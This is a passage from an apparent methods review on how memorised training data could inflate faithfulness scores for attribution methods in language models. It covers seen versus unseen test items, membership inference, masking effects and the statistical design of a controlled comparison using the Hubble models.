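New articles are mostly about people, places and organisations that already existed. Suppose a local newspaper reports on a match Newport County played last week. The result is new, but the club's town, its ground and perhaps most of its players are not. If a researcher asks which town the home team comes from, the model can answer from memory even though the article is a week old. Asking for the score avoids this, although a model could guess a common score such as 1–0. The report may also reuse background paragraphs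 from older articles.

Splitting texts by date can affect a comparison between seen and unseen data. WikiMIA, a benchmark for detecting training data, labels Wikipedia articles as seen or unseen based on whether they date from before or after a model's cutoff. *Hubble* reports that later analyses showed that clues to the date in the text are enough to tell the two groups apart without using the model. In a study of faithfulness, old and new articles could also differ in subject, length or how often they repeat a fact, and any of these differences could change the scores.

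This control also expires, because the developer of the next model may collect the new text once it is online. Each new model therefore needs a new test set.

### Invented people and altered facts

Researchers can invent facts that a model has not seen. The Hubble biographies, for example, fill a template with randomly chosen details. One describes Dora Sloan, an American competitive diver born in Phoenix, Arizona, on May 15, 1968. The Hubble team did not use it this way, but this biography could serve as the passage for a question about where Sloan was born. A model that never trained on the biography has to read the answer from the passage or guess, while a model that trained on enough copies may recall it.

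These biographies could also separate the kinds of recall that affect faithfulness scores differently. With 16 copies of a biography in its training data, the eight-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied missing details with close to 100% accuracy when the prompt contained the biography up to that point, but did much worse when the prompt contained only the name. Exact copies therefore seem to produce recall that depends on the wording of the passage, which masking would disturb. Training on paraphrases instead improved recall from the name alone when the number of copies was high. This kind of recall would probably survive masking of the passage, because the name would also appear in the question.

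The biographies are so simple, with one fact per sentence, that a short explanation will score well even without memorisation. High scores on these texts would therefore be weak evidence of how a method performs on a long article.

Teaching a model invented facts can also take a lot of text. Bordt and Pawelczyk used four texts about fictitious subjects and produced 10,000 paraphrases of each. During training, a program inserted more or fewer paraphrases depending on how well the model had learned the facts. By the end, the insertions had changed 26 million tokens of training data, and the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. A model with 1.5 billion parameters may need this much repetition to learn a fact well enough to use it in answering a new question, though larger models usually need less.

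An easier option is to alter a fact in an existing text, as Sun and colleagues did when they changed a passage to place the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara. The answer in the passage is then new, but the model may have seen the rest of the text and memorised the original answer. The change can also introduce a contradiction that ordinary unseen text does not contain, for example if the passage still mentions a Welsh league.

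The remembered answer can also distort scores that use a log scale, which makes altered facts a poor substitute for unseen ones when such scores are used. Suppose a model gives the answer in the passage a probability of 0.95 for both Dora Sloan and the altered club. Without the decisive sentence, it might give "Phoenix" a probability of 0.02, since that is a reasonable guess for an American's birthplace, but "Ankara" only 0.001, because it remembers "Newport". An explanation that names the decisive sentence then gets a top-k drop of 3.9 for the invented person and 6.9 for the altered club. The explanations are equally good, but the memory of the true fact raises the second score. Comprehensiveness, which uses probabilities instead of logarithms, would hardly differ, at 0.93 and 0.95.

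### Inferring exposure from the model's probabilities

A researcher who doesn't have the training data can use membership inference, which tries to infer from the model's behaviour whether it has seen a text. Training on a text raises the probability the model assigns to it, so the simplest test classifies a text as seen if the average log-probability of its tokens is high. Another test, Min-K%, averages only the least probable tokens, because an unseen text is more likely to contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability.

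Researchers usually grade these tests by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. A coin flip would achieve 0.5. *Hubble* is a good place to measure this, because chance decided which texts went into the training data. The table gives the best result of four tests on its eight-billion-parameter model that trained on 500 billion tokens:

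| Planted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from less popular books | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Invented biographies | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| MMLU exam questions | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Membership inference works almost perfectly on texts the model has seen 64 times and hardly at all on texts it has seen once. An AUC of 0.58 is of little practical use. At that AUC, if a researcher takes an even mixture of seen and unseen texts and keeps the lower-scoring half as "unseen", the model will have seen about 44% of the texts kept. This assumes that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

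*CheckMIABench* (2026) gives a similar result for ordinary training data. It takes Pythia models partway through training and compares texts they have already seen with texts that come later in the same random order. It also trains classifiers on the texts alone, to check that the wording doesn't reveal which texts the model has seen. None of the tests had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

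Even if a text leaves no detectable trace in the model's probabilities, the model may already know the facts in it, and this knowledge can affect an explanation. The model may have learned those facts from many other pages, none of which makes this particular wording much more probable. If the model has seen the text only once and shows no trace of it, the exact wording plausibly has little effect on an explanation.

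Rewording or translating a problem can make a contamination test much less likely to flag it. He and colleagues collected mathematics problems whose text a model could complete exactly, and treated them as contaminated. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a test based on the text's overall probability flagged 87.6% of the original problems, but only 29.2% after rewording and 10.8% after translation into French. They inferred contamination from the model's behaviour and took the clean problems from other benchmarks, so these figures do not measure how well the test detects known training data.

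He et al. also tested their detector on problems they knew a model had seen. They fine-tuned the model on these problems until it could complete the text of 78.5% of them exactly. The detector, which tracks how the model's preference for an answer develops from layer to layer, flagged only 45.1%.

In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four models on Arabic translations of MMLU test questions, then tested them on the English originals. Accuracy rose for all four models, with Mistral 7B going from 57.7% to 69.0%. However, a refined version of Min-K% did not detect that the models had been trained on the questions, with an AUC between 0.33 and 0.44. Some of the gain may come from practice with the format, because the models in the clean condition had fewer training examples.

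The results were less consistent on XQuAD, where the prompt includes a passage with the answer. Two models improved steadily, but Mistral's score collapsed at the highest exposure. Having seen a test item may matter less for accuracy when the model can read the answer, but it could still change how the model responds when a researcher masks the passage.

Using these tests to select items would also introduce a bias. Models assign higher probability to simple, conventional text whether or not they have seen it. A "seen" group chosen by probability would therefore contain easier passages, whose faithfulness scores could differ for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

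### What each method guarantees

In this table, "wording" is the text of the test item, "fact" is the answer to the question, and "document" is the source of the passage.

| Method | Wording unseen? | Fact unseen? | Document unseen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out items that a matching model trained on | Yes, if the researcher also removes copies and near-copies | Only if the fact is invented or no other page states it | Yes, under the same condition as for wording |
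| Exact search of all the training data | Yes for exact copies, no for paraphrases | No | Yes for exact copies, no for edited versions |
| Search by similar wording or meaning | Likely, but not guaranteed | No | Likely, but not guaranteed |
| Text from after the cutoff | Yes, except for reused passages | Only for facts about the new events | Yes |
| Invented facts | Yes, if the text was unpublished at the cutoff | Yes, though the model may guess correctly | Yes, under the same condition as for wording |
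| Altered facts in existing text | Only for the altered words | Yes for the altered fact, but the model may know the original | No |
| Membership inference | No | No | No |

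## Designing a comparison of seen and unseen data

An attribution method's average faithfulness score differs widely between datasets for reasons other than whether the model has read them, so a gap between a benchmark the model has read and texts it has not is weak evidence of memorisation. In Trinh and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B, removing the part of the context that ContextCite ranked highest lowered the log-probability of the answer by an average of 64.2 on the question-answering dataset TyDiQA, 41.7 on HotpotQA and 34.1 on Natural Questions. For TokenShapley, the average drop was 11.2 on TyDiQA and 0.9 on HotpotQA. All these datasets had been public for years when Llama 3 came out, so gaps of this size can arise even when neither dataset is new.

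Ordinary features of a dataset can produce such gaps:

- **Answer length.** The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so a long answer has more to lose than a single name.
- **Answer type.** Without the passage, a model may still give "yes" a probability of 0.5, but it would give an unfamiliar surname almost none. Comprehensiveness can then hardly exceed 0.5 on the first question and can approach 1 on the second.
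- **Length and redundancy.** Removing three sentences does less damage if the passage has 100 sentences or repeats the answer elsewhere.
- **Difficulty.** If the model gives its answer a probability of only 0.4 to begin with, masking can't lower it by more than 0.4.

A researcher can try to match the two datasets on these features, but only on those someone has thought to measure. Keeping the items the same and changing the model is safer.

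### The same items in two models

The comparison needs two models that differ only in whether they trained on the test items. Zhang and colleagues define counterfactual memorisation by comparing accuracy in this way, and a researcher could compare faithfulness scores instead. *Hubble* provides suitable models. Its eight main models cover every combination of two sizes, two amounts of training text, and training data with or without planted texts. Three more models each received only one kind of planted text. An effect of memorised biographies should therefore be absent from the model whose only planted texts were test sets.

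The items should ask about invented facts, so that the model that has not seen the planted texts cannot know the answers. Some questions should require combining two sentences, because an additive surrogate's R² can rise only slightly on questions that one sentence answers. The researcher should select items using only the model that has not seen the planted texts, since a filter based on the other model's answers could favour particular kinds of recall. The researcher should then give both models the same prompt and masks, and track the probability of the same answer in both.

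The next step is to check that the second model, which was exposed to the items, has memorised them. Trinh and colleagues did this by testing accuracy without any context, but that check misses recall triggered by a cue in the passage. A second check could replace the answer in the passage with a dash, as Basu and colleagues did. If the exposed model still gives the invented birthplace and the other model does not, something in the passage or question has triggered a memory. Comparing this result with the no-context result shows whether the passage was needed to trigger it.

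The comparison should include several attribution methods, some of which compute their scores without removing text. Each explanation should also be tested on both models. Suppose the explanation from the unexposed model has a faithfulness score of 0.50 on that model and 0.62 on the exposed one. Since the explanation is the same, the rise must come from how the exposed model responds to masking. If a new explanation computed on the exposed model scores 0.70 there, the additional 0.08 comes from the method choosing different tokens.

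For every item, the researcher should publish the raw scores, the scores rescaled by the no-context baseline, and the mean and variance of the output under masking, because an output that barely changes lowers R².

### Random tokens of equal number

An explanation that names twenty tokens should do better than twenty tokens chosen at random. *ICE* turns this into a formal test. It keeps the 20% of tokens that a method ranks highest, deletes or replaces the rest, and calculates rescaled sufficiency. It then does the same with 50 random sets of equal size. The share of random sets that the explanation beats is its win rate, and 50% is roughly what chance would give. The test also produces a p-value for each input:

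p = (1 + number of random sets that score at least as well) / 51

An explanation that beats 46 of the 50 sets has a win rate of 92%, but its p-value is 5/51, or 0.098, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. The test therefore needs many inputs. The ICE study used 500 inputs from each of four English datasets, with seven models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and two attribution methods, one based on attention and one on gradients.

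Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations had a win rate below 50%, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. In several short film reviews, the gradient method chose "a" and ignored adjectives such as "gorgeous". Another eight combinations had win rates between 50% and 55%, which *ICE* classes as near random, so the explanation method had no clear advantage over random tokens in almost half of the combinations.

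A high raw score can hide a failure to beat random selection. A separate ICE experiment removed steps from models' written reasoning instead of tokens from the input. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a raw comprehensiveness of 0.95 on a set of commonsense questions, but the selected steps beat random ones only 19% of the time. Removing almost any steps damaged the answer. The raw score and the random test disagreed in 53 of 120 such comparisons, and in 49 of those the selected steps passed on raw score but failed the random test.

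When outputs are flat, the win rate has the advantage that rescaling does not affect it. Rescaling subtracts the same baseline and divides by the same number for every set of tokens, so it does not change which set wins, however small the denominator is. But the win rate does depend on how many tokens recall needs. If recall needs one token, a random 20% of the passage contains that token 20% of the time, so a perfect explanation beats only 80% of the random sets and ties with the rest. If recall needs two tokens together, random sets contain both only about 4% of the time, so a perfect explanation wins about 96% of its comparisons. Memorisation that depends on a single cue could therefore lower the win rate while raising R². Reporting the average score of the random tokens next to the win rate would help readers detect this.

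Hase and colleagues used a tougher baseline, random search, which tries many random sets and keeps the one with the best score. With about 1,000 model runs allowed per explanation, LIME scored worse than random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. A method that uses hundreds of runs to look for a good explanation should also be compared with random search, because a single random set is chosen without any searching.

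### Scores that rise when more words remain

A researcher who fixes the number of tokens can easily draw random sets of equal size. With some newer faithfulness scores, the number varies because each token is kept with a probability equal to its attribution score, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attribution method that gives every token a fairly high score therefore keeps a lot of the text.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that sufficiency scores can be misleading when attribution methods keep different amounts of text. On film reviews, random attribution scores kept 80 words on average, while four gradient-based methods kept between 18 and 21. Because the random scores left more of the review in place, they got a higher sufficiency, 0.132 compared with 0.086 to 0.089 for the gradient-based methods, on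 a version of the score where higher is better.

Their correction raises every attribution score s to a power α, which they choose so that each method keeps the same expected share π of the words:

average of s^α over all tokens = π

Suppose one method gives four words scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, so it keeps 2.4 words on average. Another gives them scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, so it keeps 1.7. Squaring the first method's scores gives 0.81, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.04. This preserves the ranking of the words, and both methods now keep 1.7 words on average. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise the results as the area under the curve.

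After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both main models, but on comprehensiveness they still did better than three of the eight attribution methods on one model and two on the other. Equalising the amount of text therefore does not replace the random baseline.

A comparison of seen and unseen items particularly needs this correction, because memorisation could change how many words a method keeps. If a model no longer relies on the passage, its attribution scores may be mostly noise. Rescaling noise to the range from 0 to 1 can give an average near one half, whereas one decisive token among unimportant ones gives a low average. The method would then keep more words after exposure, and its uncorrected sufficiency could rise even though its explanation had become useless.

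### Masks unlike anything in training

Masking can change a model's output because it removes information or because the model was not trained on masked text. In 2021, Hase and colleagues tried to separate these effects by training classifiers on both the original training examples and masked copies of them. This lowered accuracy on intact text by only 0.7 percentage points on average, but it changed the faithfulness scores a great deal. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the best explanations found by random search had a comprehensiveness of 0.56 for ordinary models and 0.32 for models also trained on masked text.

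Hase and colleagues conclude that high scores are easier to get on unfamiliar inputs, because it's easier to find a set of tokens whose removal pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. Some of the fall in scores may instead come from a real change in how the model works, since a model trained on masked text may learn to answer from whichever words remain.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines faithfulness in a way that makes a masking test valid only if the model has trained on such masks. That paper's model, Steerling-8B, learns to reconstruct text with anywhere from none to all of the tokens masked, so a partly masked prompt is a normal input for it. Models that only learn to predict the next token need extra training to meet this condition. In a memorisation study, that training would have to use texts other than the test items, because masked copies of the test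 items would expose the model to them.

Fine-tuning can unintentionally change how a model responds to masks. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, compared an instruction-tuned Gemma model with a version fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They counted a masked sentence as unnatural if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. When the mask was a placeholder for unknown words, at least 97% of masked sentences were unnatural for the instruction-tuned model, compared with less than 2% for the fine-tuned one. Kang and colleagues used the same kind of placeholder in SPEX.

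When a study compares a model before and after fine-tuning, as Trinh and colleagues do, the fine-tuned model may therefore seem to depend less on its passage only because it is no longer disrupted by masks. This is another reason to fine-tune a control model on unrelated text in the same format.

The choice of mask can also reverse a conclusion. For attention-based explanations of Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, *ICE* reports a win rate of 86.4% with the other tokens deleted and 42.6% with them replaced by tokens from other examples. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that the ranking of attribution methods also varied with the mask, much more on the instruction-tuned model than on the fine-tuned one. A researcher should therefore use at least two kinds of mask and give little weight to an effect that appears under only one.

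### Subtracting the change on items neither model saw

Exposure to the planted items may come with other changes, such as a different response to masks. To remove these, the researcher needs a second group of items that neither model has seen. Hubble has such items, because chance left some candidate texts out of the training data altogether. The estimate is then

effect of exposure = change in score on planted items − change in score on items neither model saw

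Economists call this a difference-in-differences. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) uses it to measure how much training on a text raises its log-probability, and it also works for a faithfulness score. It assumes that both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount on average without the exposure. Assigning items to the groups at random makes this assumption reasonable.

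Here is an example with invented numbers for comprehensiveness:

| Items and tokens removed | Model without the planted items | Model with them | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted items, named tokens | 0.50 | 0.62 | +0.12 |
| Items neither model saw, named tokens | 0.51 | 0.55 | +0.04 |
| Planted items, random tokens | 0.10 | 0.13 | +0.03 |
| Items neither model saw, random tokens | 0.10 | 0.12 | +0.02 |

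The score rose by 0.12 on the exposed items and by 0.04 on items that neither model had seen, so the estimated effect of exposure is 0.08. The same estimate for random tokens is 0.01, so exposure raised the explanation's advantage over random tokens by 0.07.

The subtraction cannot remove a masking effect that is specific to memorised text. Gaps in a passage may disrupt a model more if it has memorised the passage than if the passage is new to it. In that case, removing random tokens should also do more damage on the planted items, so the example includes random removals to test for this.

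### How many items

The number of items depends on how much the change in score varies from one item to the next. If the standard deviation of that change is 0.20, detecting an average change of 0.05 with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.20² / 0.05² ≈ 126 items

With 80% power, the study would detect a real change of this size four times out of five. This power calculation covers one group of items in two models. The difference-in-differences compares two groups, each with its own random variation, so it needs about 252 items in each group if both have the same standard deviation.

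A comparison needs far fewer items if both models are tested on the same ones, because an item that is easy to explain in one model is usually easy to explain in the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for model comparisons in general. But the reduction is easy to miscalculate. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 in each model and a correlation of 0.5 between models. The standard deviation of the difference is also 0.20, which gives 126 items. Applying the reduction for pairing to only one model's variance, when the difference includes both, would give 63. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows that three of five common ways to plan a sample make this mistake easy.

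Several questions about the same passage are not independent evidence. On DROP, Miller found that the correct standard error of a model's average score was three times the usual one, which treats questions as independent, because the dataset had 9,622 questions but only 588 passages. If changes in faithfulness scores clustered as strongly, a study would need about nine times as many questions. Using one question per passage avoids this problem.

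Testing many methods and scores also produces more false positives. With four methods and four scores, a strict correction for 16 tests would raise the required sample from 126 items to about 231, or from 252 to about 462 per group.

### What the possible results would mean

In this table, each change is the change on planted items minus the change on items that neither model saw.

| Result | Meaning |
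|---|---|
| Sufficiency, comprehensiveness, LDS and R² all improve for the named tokens, with little change for random ones | The model probably recalls answers from single cues. The scores are correct for this model but too high as a guide to unseen text. |
| Sufficiency improves for random tokens too, while comprehensiveness and output variance fall | Recall does not need the passage. The better sufficiency has nothing to do with the explanation. |
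| Comprehensiveness rises by as much for random tokens as for named ones | Masking disrupts memorised text more in general. The method has not become better at finding the important tokens. |
| An additive surrogate's R² falls, while a surrogate with interactions keeps its score | Recall needs several cues together. |
| Raw scores change but rescaled scores do not | The no-context baseline probably accounts for the change. |
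| The order of the attribution methods changes | A ranking from memorised benchmarks may not hold for new text. |

Opposite effects could cancel out in an average, so the researcher should report results separately for items where the exposed model needs the passage to recall the answer and items where it does not.

Exposure to the items could change how the methods rank. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that method A has a comprehensiveness of 0.60 and method B has 0.55 on the model that has not seen the items, while on the exposed model A has 0.61 and B has 0.66. Someone who relied on the exposed model's scores would choose B for new text, where A would probably do better. But methods with nearly equal scores can swap places by chance, so the researcher should test whether the gap between them changed. In this example, it changed by 0.10.

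A non-significant result does not show that there is no effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore uses an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within set limits. With 252 items per group, the 90% confidence interval extends about 0.03 on either side of the estimate. If the researcher has decided in advance that changes smaller than 0.05 do not matter, an estimate within 0.02 of zero would rule out an effect large enough to matter in either direction.

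That paper also compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent difference must be a false alarm. The equivalent here would be to run the whole analysis on two models, neither of which has seen the items. The study also needs a case where an effect is likely, such as the texts that Hubble planted 256 times. If the scores are unchanged for those texts, although the checks show that the model has memorised them, that would be good evidence that memorisation does not inflate the scores on that kind of material. The same result for texts planted once would be much weaker evidence, because the model may not have memorised them.
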